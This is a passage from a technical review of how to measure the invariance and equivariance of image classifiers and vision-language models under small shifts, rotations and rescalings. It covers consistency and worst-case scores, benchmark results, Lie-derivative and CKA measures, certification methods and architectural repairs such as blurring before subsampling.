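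Rotations, rescalings and fractional shifts also require interpolation, which changes fine detail, so a changed label may be due to the resampling and not to the movement. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested open vision-language models on 133 kinds and strengths of image change. Resampling and geometric distortions caused the largest drops in accuracy, up to 34 percentage points, whereas a severe loss of brightness lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on average. Rotating an image and then rotating it back is a useful control, because if the label still changes, the new angle was not the cause.

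Resizing an image after shifting it can change the size of the shift. If a test moves a 448-pixel crop window by one pixel and then shrinks the crop to 224 pixels, the network receives a half-pixel shift. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) compare only rankings across model families because a 16-pixel shift is a different fraction of the input for models that resize images differently.

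Finally, the tester has to choose whether to compare labels, scores or features. For a vision-language model, the final answer needs its own test even if the visual features look stable. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* reports that the visual encoder of one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, appears to retain rotation invariance that is lost once the language component is attached.

### Consistency and the worst case

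Suppose that the test has N images and n transformations. Consistency is the share of all trials in which the output stays the same:

consistency = (1/Nn) Σₓ Σ_g 1[f(gx) = f(x)],

where 1[…] is 1 if the equality holds and 0 if it doesn't. The worst-case version counts an image only if its output survives every transformation:

worst-case consistency = (1/N) Σₓ min_g 1[f(gx) = f(x)].

Shifman and Weiss call the second quantity adversarial robustness. Replacing f(x) in it with the correct label y gives worst-case accuracy.

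A model can have 97% consistency even when many images change label under at least one shift. Testing 100 images under the eight possible one-pixel shifts (left, right, up, down and the four diagonals) gives 800 trials, and 97% consistency means that the label changed in 24 of them. Worst-case consistency, the share of images whose label stays the same under every shift, is 76% if those changes occur in 24 different images, but 97% if they all occur in three images that change label under every shift.

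For n shifts and a consistency of c, the worst-case consistency lies between 1 − n(1 − c) and c. The lower limit falls quickly as n grows. At 97% consistency with 34 shifts, it is below zero, so every image could have a shift that changes its label.

Consistency is the appropriate score for a camera that takes one picture from a slightly random position. The worst-case score is appropriate if someone can choose the position to cause an error, or if the camera passes through many positions and a single error would be serious. In a shaky video at 30 frames per second, the label would change about once a second at 97% consistency.

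Comparing accuracy before and after the transformation cannot replace either score, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*. Let h be the share of images that go from right to wrong, r the share that go from wrong to right, and w the share that go from one wrong label to another. Accuracy falls by only h − r, because corrections offset new errors, while the share of changed labels is h + r + w.

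Wani and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open vision-language model, on multiple-choice questions about cyclically shifted images. In 27,944 trials, 694 answers went from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right. These switches affected 4.7% of the answers but lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points.

### One-pixel tests of older CNNs

Azulay and Weiss made the first systematic measurements of this kind. They tested six trained networks from Keras and PyTorch on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, changing each photograph in four ways. The first moved a random crop window diagonally by one pixel. The second shrank the image to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black canvas and moved it by one pixel. The third did the same but filled the rest of the canvas with colours blended from the image. The fourth kept the image's position fixed and enlarged it by one pixel.

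The differences were invisible to a person, but for some networks and protocols the label changed almost 30% of the time. The table gives the share of changed labels for two of the protocols.

| Network | Package | Crop | Black canvas |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| VGG16 | Keras | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| ResNet-50 | Keras | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet-121 | PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |

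The often-quoted figure of 30% comes from small pictures on a canvas. These look unlike most training images, and networks fail less on typical ones. For ordinary crops the rate was between 5% and 14%. That is still high for a change nobody can see, particularly because Azulay and Weiss measured consistency rather than the worst case, applying the same fixed shift to every image without searching for a harmful one.

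The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, but one changed its predicted label more than twice as often as the other under crop shifts. The failure rate therefore depends on the trained weights, and a result reported for "ResNet-50" may not hold for a version with different weights.

A label can also change because two classes were almost tied. To check for this, Azulay and Weiss measured how much the probability of the original top class changed. For the Keras ResNet-50, the average change was 0.058 with crops and 0.093 on the black canvas. These are averages over all images, most of which kept their label, so for some images the probability must have changed by far more than is needed to reverse a near-tie.

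### Searching for the worst rotation and translation

Engstrom and colleagues did search for harmful transformations. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with translations of up to about a tenth of the image's width and height, which is 24 pixels for their ImageNet photographs. Their grid had 31 angles and five values for each direction of translation, or 775 combinations per image. An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly at every grid point. A standard ResNet-50, which had an accuracy of 76.0% on unchanged photographs, scored as follows:

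| Transformations | Random choice | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Translations only | 73.2% | 60.4% |
| Rotations only | 67.9% | 45.0% |
| Both together | 63.4% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell further, from 92.6% on unchanged images to 2.8% in the worst case. However, a 30-degree tilt is not a small camera movement. The first row is closest to the running claim, and there the worst case lowered accuracy by about 16 percentage points, while a random translation lowered it by fewer than three.

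These translations and rotations cut off part of the image and leave black areas, which could have caused the errors. Engstrom and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with networks trained and tested on images with a border wide enough to keep all the content in the frame. The worst-case accuracy on ImageNet was even lower, at 15.4%, so missing content does not explain the failures.

Harmful transformations were easy to find. Choosing the worst of ten random ones for each image reduced ImageNet accuracy to 47.8%. Following the model's gradient for 200 steps reduced it only to 63.1%, about the same as a single random transformation. Testing only with gradients, the usual way to attack pixel values, would therefore have made the network seem far more robust than it was.

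Training can also affect the two scores differently. When Engstrom and colleagues trained the network on random rotations and translations from the same range, its accuracy on random transformations rose from 63.4% to 68.6%, but its worst-case accuracy rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%. Training on the worst of ten random transformations raised worst-case accuracy to 52.8% without reducing accuracy on unchanged photographs.

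### Crop shifts and larger models

The networks in these early tests are small by current standards. Shifman and Weiss repeated the one-pixel test on newer models by shifting the crop of ImageNet photographs.

They compared two outputs: the predicted label and the image's nearest neighbour, meaning the image with the most similar features among 1,300 others of the same class. If a shift changes the nearest neighbour, the features have moved enough to affect a simple search task. Every column of the table except the last shows results for one-pixel shifts.

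| Model | Accuracy | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift | Nearest neighbour, worst shift | Label, worst shift, size 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 94.5% | 86.5% | 46.3% | 69.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 97.9% | 94.4% | 65.6% | 85.7% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 97.6% | 93.5% | 62.4% | 84.2% |
| Alias-free CNN | 74.9% | 99.1% | 97.3% | 89.8% | 87.7% |

DINOv2's predicted label stays the same in 97.6% of random trials, but for 6.5% of images, at least one one-pixel shift changes it. With shifts of 9 pixels, this consistency is still 95.9%, but the share of images whose label can change rises to almost 16%. Reporting only consistency would make the size of the shift seem to have little effect.

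The nearest-neighbour figures look much worse. Under the worst one-pixel shift, the nearest neighbour stays the same for only 62.4% of images with DINOv2 and 57.0% with OpenCLIP, the model trained on two billion images. This measure is strict because all the candidates belong to one class. The two best may be almost equally similar to the image, so a tiny change in the features can swap them. The figures are good evidence that the features change, but they do not show by how much, and an application that needs only the class may be unaffected.

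Michaeli and colleagues built the alias-free network to be exactly invariant to cyclic shifts. It is the most stable of the four but also the least accurate, and its nearest neighbour still changes for about 10% of images under some one-pixel crop shift. Moving the crop window one pixel to the right is equivalent to shifting the image cyclically and then replacing one column of pixels. Since the network is invariant to the cyclic shift, the replaced pixels at the edge must cause all of these changes. A proof of invariance to cyclic shifts therefore doesn't cover the new pixels that enter the frame when a real camera moves. Shifman and Weiss reduce the failures by choosing the crop with a fixed rule.

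### Vision-language models

*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) extended such tests to models that answer questions about images. The researchers changed each image in 27 ways, including horizontal cyclic shifts, padding or cropping by up to 16 pixels, rescaling, rotation by 30 degrees either way, and distracting text. They tested two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 560 images from NaturalBench, whose questions about photographs look easy to people but are hard for models. In the table, "trials" is the share of changed images that got a different answer, and "images" is the share of images whose answer changed at least once.

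| Change | GPT-4o, trials | GPT-4o, images | Gemini 2.0 Flash, trials | Gemini 2.0 Flash, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic shift of up to 16 pixels | 8% | 19% | 7% | 17% |
| Padding or cropping | 8% | 18% | 7% | 17% |
| Rescaling to 90% | 8% | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 8% | 15% | 8% | 16% |

Each image had eight shifts, all multiples of four pixels. If each shift had an independent 8% chance of changing GPT-4o's answer, the answer would have changed at least once for about 49% of the images. It did so for only 19%, so the changes cluster in a minority of sensitive images. Rescaling has the same value in both columns because each image was rescaled only once. With 560 images, each share is uncertain by about three percentage points, so the gap between the two models is weak evidence of a real difference.

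Rosenfeld and colleagues report that at least one of the 27 changes altered GPT-4o's answer for 93% of images, but nearly all of that comes from the distracting text, some of which instructed the model to give a particular answer. The figure in the rotation row also needs care, because it includes questions whose answer should change when the image rotates.

Sensitivity to shifts can warn that a model's answer may be wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that models were far more likely to be right on images where their answer stayed the same under every shift. They also found that the stability of small open models' answers helped predict when a large closed model would be correct.

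Newer open models have not clearly improved. Wani and colleagues found that cyclic shifts of the same kind changed 6.2% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers, affecting 16.8% of images. Larger models were more accurate but not more stable. Across all the changes tested, including changes to the text, the share of images with at least one changed answer was 37.6% for the 2-billion-parameter model, 47.6% for the 4-billion and 39.7% for the 8-billion.

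GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are long superseded, and there appears to be no published test of how the leading closed models of 2026 respond to shifts of a few pixels. The nearest results are for other changes, such as those in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on multi-step physics questions after making the images slightly brighter or darker. At least one of 15 random changes altered GPT-5.5's answer on 9.6% of questions and Claude Opus 4.8's on 21.7%, although the two models had almost the same accuracy on the original images (93.2% and 91.8%).

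Jung and colleagues tested rotations of 1.5 to 4 degrees only on open models and medical images. For 57.3% of questions with Qwen3-VL-8B and 63.0% with Gemma-3-12B, they found at least one rotation that changed the answer. They made repeated attempts on each image, so these rates are much higher than the chance that a single rotation would change the answer.

A closed model's answers can vary even when the image does not, so a test of one should include a second run on unchanged images. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribed 167 of 170 diagrams exactly, and then all 170 when it received the same images again. It got 167 right under a mild perspective distortion and 169 under a smooth warp of 3 pixels. Neither result can be distinguished from ordinary variation between runs. This is encouraging for one recent model on a task that is easy for it, but it is weak evidence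 about harder questions.

Recent models still fail when the camera moves a long way. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna recognised every scene from the original viewpoint but only 31% after the viewpoint turned by 45 degrees or more, compared with 82% for a human observer. Such a turn changes what is visible, so the result is not evidence about how models handle a movement of a few pixels.

### What a finite set of tests leaves open

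There are 48 whole-pixel shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, so a tester can run them all. Doing so gives the exact worst-case score over those shifts for the images tested.

Angles, sizes and fractional shifts vary continuously, so a grid of test values always leaves gaps. Engstrom and colleagues used a grid with angles 2 degrees apart. When they plotted the angles at which ImageNet classifiers failed, those angles did not form one continuous range. An image might be classified correctly at 4 and 6 degrees but wrongly at 5, which the grid skips. Worst-case accuracy measured on a grid can therefore be higher than the true value, but never lower.

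Testing only the largest permitted change can miss the hardest case. In *4MT-VLM*, the hardest viewpoint change was 135 degrees rather than 180, possibly because the view from the opposite side resembles a mirror image of the scene.

A finer grid shows roughly how much the coarse one missed. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that checking 7,500 transformations per image lowered accuracy only slightly. This is good evidence that the original grid was adequate for those networks, although transformations between the finer grid's points remain untested. Grid testing also requires much more computation as the number of parameters grows. A camera can move in three directions and turn about three axes, so testing ten values for each would require a million combinations per image.

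Because the images are a sample too, a network that passes every test on 1,000 random images could still fail on about 0.3% of the images they were drawn from.

Digital transformations also only approximate the effects of a real camera. Physical tests are slow, so it helps to know which images to try first. Wei and colleagues ranked images by the probability 44 classifiers gave to the correct class under digital corruptions, then checked for failures on photographs of the same images displayed on a screen. The 20% of images ranked riskiest contained 67% of the failures under mild conditions, compared with 58% when they ranked by the classifier's confidence on the original image.

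### Certificates for continuous transformations

A certificate covers the values between grid points by proving that the label stays correct for every value in a range. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents a fast method for this, Super-DeepG. It splits the range into short intervals, for example 1 degree of rotation each, and finds a lower and an upper limit for every pixel's value in each interval. Each limit is a straight line, a·θ + b, where θ is the angle.

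To find the lower line, the method computes the pixel's interpolated value at a few sample angles and fits a line beneath those values. The line may still be too high somewhere between the samples, so the method calculates how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change, and uses this to lower the line.

Suppose a 1-degree interval is cut into ten equal parts, the gap is at least 0.02 at each midpoint, and the gap can change by at most 0.6 per degree. Every angle is within 0.05 degrees of a midpoint, so the gap can shrink by at most 0.03 and can't fall below −0.01. Lowering the line by 0.01 therefore makes it a valid lower limit for every angle in the interval. The same method works for the upper line.

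A verifier then passes these limits through the network, layer by layer, to obtain a lowest and a highest possible score for each class. If the lowest score of the correct class is above the highest score of every other class, no angle in the interval can change the label. The image receives a certificate if this holds for all the intervals. Cohen and colleagues report these results for 100 test images from each dataset:

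| Dataset | Range | Correct when unchanged | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation, 30 degrees either way | 98% | 98% | 0.40 |
| MNIST | Translation, 1 pixel in each direction | 99% | 98% | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation, 10 degrees either way | 74% | 65% | 1.90 |

The translation result covers every fractional shift within the range, which a grid cannot do. The method is much faster than its predecessor, DeepG, which took 211 seconds per image for the first row.

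The network may classify an image correctly at every rotation in the range even if the verifier can't certify it. The limits contain every image that the rotation can produce, but also many that it can't, and a certificate has to cover them all. With intervals of 6 degrees instead of 1, the certified share on MNIST fell from 98% to 86% for the same network and images. The true worst-case accuracy therefore lies between the certified share and the accuracy on a grid.

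This distance is large for realistic networks. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small pictures, Cohen and colleagues could certify only 18% of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees either way, and the older DeepG could not handle that network. A certificate also covers only the chosen images and a mathematical model of the movement. Rotating a stored picture brings in no new scenery and does not change the perspective. The certificates in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* cover changes of camera viewpoint. According to that paper, verifiers that always reach a definite answer work only on small networks when used alone, but combining them with verifiers that may leave a case undecided can give definite answers for large models too.

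Other certificates are probabilistic. They use tests on many random versions of an image to guarantee its label with a stated confidence. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) offers an exact certificate for models that match images to text descriptions, but it covers changes of meaning within the model's feature space, such as how triangular a dumpling looks, and not shifts of the input pixels.

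## Measuring equivariance inside a network

A stable label is weak evidence about the features behind it. When an image shifts, the features may shift with it exactly, or they may change irregularly without altering which class scores highest. In an extreme case, Kvinge and colleagues found that when an image rotated, the class probabilities of networks with random weights changed less than those of trained networks, but the features just before the classifier changed much more, relative to the usual differences between images. The researchers suspect that the probabilities were stable because an untrained network hardly responds to its input.

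Features are also harder to test than labels. An invariant label should stay the same, whereas equivariant features may change as long as they follow a fixed rule g′, which is usually unknown for a hidden layer. This rule need not resemble the transformation of the image. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a layer whose feature map shifts when the image rotates.

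A useful test of equivariance must check whether a layer's features transform by a rule simple enough for later layers to use. Some rule exists whenever the features determine the image, because one can recover the image from them, transform it and compute the features again. This rule, g′ = f g f⁻¹, satisfies the definition of equivariance for any such layer. Quiroga and colleagues note that CNNs are approximately invertible, so an approximate rule very likely exists for them. To test for equivariance, one can assume a simple rule, fit one to data, or look for signs of equivariance that do not depend on knowing the rule.

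### Assuming the rule

In an ordinary CNN, the natural assumption is that the features move with the image, by the same distance divided by the total stride. The equivariance error is then the distance between the two sides of the definition:

‖f(gx) − g′f(x)‖.

In the six-pixel example at the start, the convolution output was 2 5 2 0 0 0 before the shift and 0 2 5 2 0 0 after it. Moving the first output one place gives the second, so the error is zero. With a stride of 2, the outputs are 2 2 0 and 0 5 0, and a one-pixel shift of the input should move the output by half a position. Averaging neighbours to make that half-position shift turns 2 2 0 into 1 2 1, which differs from 0 5 0 by an average of 1.7 per position. Another interpolation method might give a smaller error, but no method that preserves the sum can remove it, because the first output adds up to 4 and the second to 5.

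*REViT-v2* (2026) applies this measure to a vision transformer with built-in rotation and reflection symmetry. The test runs 1,024 ImageNet photographs through the network with random weights, so any equivariance must come from the design, not training.

The measure can also help trace an error to one component. *EquiVLA* (2026) tests whether a robot-control model's actions rotate correctly with its observations. The original model, GR00T N1.5, had an average error of 7.75. Replacing its action component with an equivariant one reduced the error to 0.84. Also making the visual features equivariant brought it close to zero, so most of the remaining error must have come from those features.

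Equivariance errors measured on features have no natural scale. Multiplying all of a network's features by ten makes the error ten times larger, but the predictions stay the same if the classifier divides them by ten. Kvinge and colleagues therefore divide their measure for the final features by the average distance between the features of different images.

### The Lie derivative

The direct error also depends on how far the tester moves the image. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoid this choice by measuring how fast the error grows as the image starts to move. Let gₜ be a transformation of size t, such as a shift by a fraction t of the image's width. The Lie derivative of f is

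𝓛f(x) = lim (t → 0) [gₜ′⁻¹ f(gₜx) − f(x)] / t.

To compute the Lie derivative of a network f, one shifts the image by a very small distance t, runs the network, shifts the output back, subtracts the original output and divides by t. If f is equivariant, shifting the output back restores the original output, so the result is zero. Class probabilities have no position to shift back, so their Lie derivative is the rate at which they change as the image shifts.

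The local equivariance error, LEE, summarises this in one number. With d output values and an average over images x, it is

LEE(f) = average of ‖𝓛f(x)‖² / d.

Automatic differentiation, the technique that computes gradients during training, gives the limit directly. The tester still has to choose an interpolation method, because a tiny shift falls between pixels.

If the Lie derivative is zero for every input and every direction of movement, the function is also equivariant to large shifts, since a large shift is made up of many tiny ones. But a low average error on photographs does not guarantee a low error under large shifts, because small errors can accumulate.

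The main advantage of the Lie derivative is that it obeys a chain rule, which divides a network's error among its layers. If layer h comes first and f follows, then

𝓛(f∘h)(x) = (𝓛f)(h(x)) + df · (𝓛h)(x),

where df describes how strongly f responds to small changes in its input. The total is the error that f adds itself, plus the error from h after f has amplified or reduced it. Applying the rule repeatedly gives one term for each layer of a deep network.

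For example, suppose the errors are single numbers. If h has an error of 0.4, and f halves small changes and adds an error of 0.1, the total is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. If f instead adds −0.2, the total is zero even though neither layer is equivariant. Gruver and colleagues plot the magnitude of each layer's term, so the plotted contributions can add up to more than the network's actual error.

### Which layers cause the error

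In the CNNs examined, much of the error came from downsampling and from nonlinear steps such as ReLU. In vision transformers, the largest single contribution came from cutting the image into patches. Layer normalisation, attention and the small networks applied to each token accounted for the rest in about equal shares. These breakdowns are averages over only 20 images, but they agree with the earlier analysis of the layers.

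In ResNet-50, each layer's share of the equivariance error was almost the same under rotation and rescaling as under translation. This is surprising because ordinary convolution has no built-in symmetry under rotation. Gruver and colleagues take this as a sign that aliasing is the main cause of error under all three transformations.

They also calculate how much translation error aliasing causes. If a wave has n cycles across the image and appears to have m after subsampling, it adds to the squared error in proportion to its squared strength times (m − n)². A wave coarse enough for the new grid keeps its number of cycles, so it adds nothing. A wave with 6 cycles, sampled at only 8 positions, looks like a wave with 2 cycles that moves in the opposite direction, so m is −2 and the factor is 64.

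A ReLU is equivariant to shifts of whole steps but not of fractional ones, as the half-pixel example at the start showed, so tests with whole-pixel shifts miss part of the error. Gruver and colleagues confirmed that a layer-by-layer test with whole-step shifts misses the nonlinear layers' contribution. A whole-pixel test of the complete network detects some of it, because a one-pixel shift at the input becomes a half-step shift after a layer of stride 2. Fractional shifts also expose the error in individual layers, but comparing layers of different sizes then requires a choice of scale. Dividing the error by the number of values in a layer or by the square root of that number led to radically different conclusions about which layers were responsible.

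### Equivariance and accuracy

Among the 410 classifiers, those with lower translation error tended to have higher ImageNet accuracy. CNNs and transformers of the same accuracy did not differ significantly in translation error, and trained transformers were often more equivariant than CNNs. Gruver and colleagues found the same link for rotation and shear, but not for stretching.

The correlation does not show that equivariance caused the higher accuracy, since the more accurate models also tend to be larger or better trained. Part of the correlation may come from measuring probabilities. A probability close to 0 or 1 hardly moves when the underlying score changes, so a confident network can have a low equivariance error even if its features are unstable. Gruver and colleagues found a similar trend when they counted changed labels under 10-pixel shifts, so the correlation isn't limited to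 tiny shifts.

These comparisons concern the output, where equivariance means invariance, so they are compatible with the finding by Bruintjes and colleagues that CNNs were more equivariant than transformers in the early and middle layers. The distinction between the output and earlier layers may also explain conflicting results for CutMix, which lowered equivariance in the middle layers in Bruintjes and colleagues' experiments but was part of a training recipe that made the output of ResNeXt-50, a close relative of ResNet-50, more equivariant.

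### Fitting the rule

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, estimate the rule from examples. For a given transformation g, they look for a matrix A and a vector b such that

f(gx) ≈ A f(x) + b

for all images. With d features, A has d² entries, far too many to fit freely. For a convolutional layer, they therefore move each feature to its expected new position and then learn only how to combine the channels in a small neighbourhood.

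They tested the fitted maps in AlexNet. They transformed a photograph, computed its features up to a chosen layer, applied a map trained to undo the transformation, and passed the result through the rest of the network. A perfect map would bring the classification error back to 43%, the rate for unchanged photographs.

| Map inserted after | Mirror image | Upside-down flip | Rescaling by 0.71 | 90-degree rotation |
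|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 44% | 75% | 61% | 75% |
| Convolutional layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 45% | 44% |
| Convolutional layer 3 | 45% | 46% | 49% | 47% |
| Convolutional layer 5 | 44% | 51% | 50% | 53% |

After the first layer, a simple linear map almost completely reverses every transformation. In the fifth layer, the maps for flips and rotations still improve accuracy but no longer fully restore it. Lenc and Vedaldi suggest that deeper features are more specialised, so it may not be possible to transform them perfectly in ways that were absent from training.

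Equivariant features do not make predictions robust unless the later layers use the rule that those features follow. In the column for upside-down photographs, the first layer's features follow a simple rule and retain what the network needs, yet AlexNet on its own gets 75% of these photographs wrong.

The fitted maps also show which channels are invariant, because an invariant channel is best predicted by its own value before the flip. In the first layer, about 55% of the channels were approximately invariant to horizontal flips, and about 55% to vertical flips. In the fifth layer, 99.6% were approximately invariant to horizontal flips but only 18.4% to vertical flips. This fits the view that learned invariance depends on the training images, since mirrored scenes are common in photographs and upside-down ones are rare.

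The best map depends on what it is meant to preserve. Lenc and Vedaldi fitted some maps to reproduce the transformed features and others to keep the classification correct. From the third layer onwards, the maps fitted to the features had a smaller feature error but a much larger classification error than the others. Two sets of features can therefore be close together and still differ in ways that affect the classification.

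Quiroga and colleagues object that the method needs a separate optimisation, covers only a limited family of maps and gives results that are hard to interpret. A poor fit is also ambiguous, because the layer may not be equivariant or may be equivariant through a map outside that family.

### Testing without a rule

Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, start from a consequence of equivariance that does not depend on the rule. If Y = f(x) and Y′ = f(gx) are related by a reversible rule g′, then each determines the other. Normalised mutual information measures how far this is true:

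NMI = 2 I(Y; Y′) / (H(Y) + H(Y′)).

H(Y) is the average amount of information in Y, and I(Y; Y′) is the amount that Y and Y′ share. The score is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated.

The horizontal Sobel filter compares the brightness on the right of each pixel with the brightness on the left. Its weights are −1 0 1 in the top row, −2 0 2 in the middle and −1 0 1 at the bottom. On a patch that is 0 except for a right-hand column of 1s, the response is 4. Rotating the patch by 180 degrees moves the bright column to the left, and the response becomes −4.

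The correct rule for this rotation is to rotate the filter's output and reverse its sign. If a tester assumes that the output only rotates, the expected response is 4 but the actual response is −4, so the measured error is 8 even though equivariance holds exactly. Mutual information does not have this problem, because 4 and −4 determine each other.

For a quarter turn, however, no rule can determine the new response from the original one. A uniform patch and a patch with a bright bottom row both give a response of 0. After a quarter turn, the uniform patch still gives 0, but the other gives 4 or −4, depending on the direction of the turn.

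Schlesinger and colleagues ran all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels through the Sobel filter and reduced the outputs to a small set of values. The equivariance score was 1 for the 180-degree rotation and 0.195 for quarter turns in either direction. The Laplacian filter, which treats all four directions alike, scored 1 for all three rotations.

Mutual information becomes useless when features are detailed enough to give every image a unique output, because any list of outputs then determines any other, even after random shuffling. With unfiltered images at full detail, the shuffled pairs had exactly as much mutual information as the real ones. For real networks, Schlesinger and colleagues therefore use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities between images.

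CKA starts with a table of the similarities between every pair of images' features, adjusted for their average. A second table does the same for the transformed images. If K and K′ are the two tables, written as long lists of numbers, then

CKA = (K · K′) / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖).

Reversing the sign of every feature leaves the score at 1, because the product of two negated numbers equals the product of the originals. Reordering the features, or applying any other rotation or reflection to the feature space, also leaves it at 1. If the hidden rule is a rotation or reflection, a score below 1 rules out exact equivariance.

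Equivariant features must score perfectly on both tests, but a perfect score on either doesn't show that the features follow a particular rule. For example, a function that gives each image its own arbitrary number has perfect mutual information because a large enough lookup table can map each image's number to that of its rotated copy, but no later layer could reasonably use such a rule.

CKA also barely responds to aliasing, which seriously limits its use for testing shifts. Schlesinger and colleagues took a network with built-in rotation equivariance, so they knew how its features should transform, and rotated 256 MNIST digits by about 115 degrees. The table below compares the true equivariance error with CKA.

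| Treatment of the feature map | Equivariance error | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Full resolution | 0.134 | 0.9994 |
| Subsampled | 0.217 | 0.9995 |
| Blurred, then subsampled | 0.153 | 0.9989 |

Subsampling raised the error by 62%, and blurring before subsampling removed most of that increase. But CKA was slightly higher for the aliased features than for the blurred ones, so a CKA of 0.999 is not evidence that a network avoids aliasing.

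However, CKA works in some cases where assuming a rule for how the output should change fails. In a test on rotated sets of points, a scaled version of the local equivariance error was 0.9999 for an exactly equivariant network and 0.25 for an untrained one, whose error was low because its output was nearly constant. CKA ranked them correctly, with 1.00 for the equivariant network and 0.54 for the untrained one. This problem with assumed rules does not affect the comparison of 410 classifiers, where the class probabilities are meant to stay the same.

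### Separating equivariance from invariance

*SEIS* gives separate scores for equivariance and invariance without requiring a predefined rule for how features change when the input is transformed. It treats each position in a feature map as a variable, with one value for every image and channel. It then uses canonical correlation analysis to find weighted sums of positions in the original maps that correlate with weighted sums in the transformed maps.

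The equivariance score is the average of these correlations. The invariance score multiplies each correlation by the similarity between the two sets of weights, so it is high only if the same information stays in the same positions. In a check on MNIST features with known shifts, rotations and rescalings, the equivariance score stayed above 0.85 while the invariance score dropped sharply. Both were near zero for a random baseline.

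When photographs were randomly rotated, shifted and rescaled by small amounts, the equivariance score of the CNN ResNet-101 fell from 0.94 in the early layers to 0.51 at the end. The score of the transformer ViT-B/16 started at 0.44, rose to 0.59 and ended at 0.47. The CNN's clear early advantage had almost disappeared by the output, which helps to reconcile the results of Bruintjes and colleagues with those of Gruver and colleagues.

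Removing the transformer's position codes lowered its average equivariance score from 0.56 to 0.47, even though such codes break exact equivariance. The network was not trained further after the change, so the removal may have damaged its features. The score also measures whether a linear map can recover spatial information, which position codes could help preserve.

Another limit, found by Schlesinger and colleagues, is that *SEIS* detects features that move to other positions but not those that move between channels, so it can miss the equivariance of networks with built-in rotation symmetry.

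### When the measures disagree

Kvinge and colleagues compared ten ordinary CNNs with ten CNNs that had built-in symmetry under 45-degree rotations. All of them trained on rotated MNIST digits and exceeded 98% accuracy, but which kind appeared more symmetric depended on the measure:

| What is compared | More equivariant or invariant |
|---|---|
| Feature maps, channel by channel | Built-in symmetry, by a wide margin |
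| Final features, by straight-line distance | Built-in symmetry, by less |
| Final features, by cosine similarity | Ordinary CNNs |
| Class probabilities | Built-in symmetry, by less |

The reversal under cosine similarity came from the scaling. Before scaling, the networks with built-in symmetry kept rotated copies closer together than the ordinary CNNs did, but the ordinary CNNs spread different images further apart. For example, if rotated copies are 1 unit apart in one network and different images are 4 apart, the ratio is 0.25. A second network with distances of 2 and 10 has a ratio of 0.2, so it counts as more invariant even though its rotated copies are further apart.

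During training, the ordinary CNNs' final features and class probabilities became more invariant, but their feature maps did not become more equivariant, apart from a small jump at the start. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that these networks acquired their invariance near the output rather than through a chain of equivariant layers.

That conclusion assumes that a rotation acts on each channel separately. A network could instead learn sets of rotated filters, so that a rotation moves responses from one channel to another. Kvinge and colleagues looked for rotated copies among the filters of trained AlexNets and found no sign of them, but they call this check preliminary.

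The measure should therefore fit the intended use. An image-search system that ranks photographs by cosine similarity needs a test based on cosine similarity, scaled by the distances between the photographs it has to tell apart. For the claim about small camera movements, a tester who cares only about the classifier's answers can measure the labels and probabilities directly, without knowing the hidden rule.

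## Choosing a repair and knowing what it guarantees

An engineer who finds that small shifts change a network's answers can augment the training images, change the network's layers, or control which part of the image it receives. Augmentation works mainly on images like those in the training set, so a guarantee has to come from changing the layers or controlling the input. The architectural guarantees below all assume circular padding and a head that ignores position, such as one that uses global pooling instead of a fully connected layer. They differ in which shifts they cover, and none covers crop shifts, the kind a moving camera produces.

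### Removing stride

If every layer has a stride of 1, the network is exactly invariant to whole-pixel cyclic shifts, for any weights and any image. Designers then use dilation, which leaves gaps between the pixels a kernel reads, so that later kernels cover the same area as before. Azulay and Weiss prove that keeping every s-th value of the dilated network's output gives exactly the output of the strided network. The dilated network therefore computes the strided network's output for every possible sampling grid, and global pooling averages over them.

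The difficulty is the amount of computation. For a small VGG network on 32-pixel images, *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* gives increases of 4, 16, 64 and 256 times in successive blocks. In a standard ResNet, the last feature maps would grow from 7 by 7 positions to 224 by 224, or 1,024 times as many values. Averaging the unmodified network's outputs over every cyclic shift of the image also gives exact invariance, but it requires 1,024 runs for a 32-by-32-pixel image.

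Even at this price the guarantee does not cover fractional shifts, because the ReLUs remain.

### Blurring before subsampling

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* proposes a change that needs much less computation. It splits max pooling into two steps, taking the maximum around every position and then subsampling, and inserts a blur between them. It replaces a stride-2 convolution with a stride-1 convolution followed by a ReLU, a blur and subsampling.

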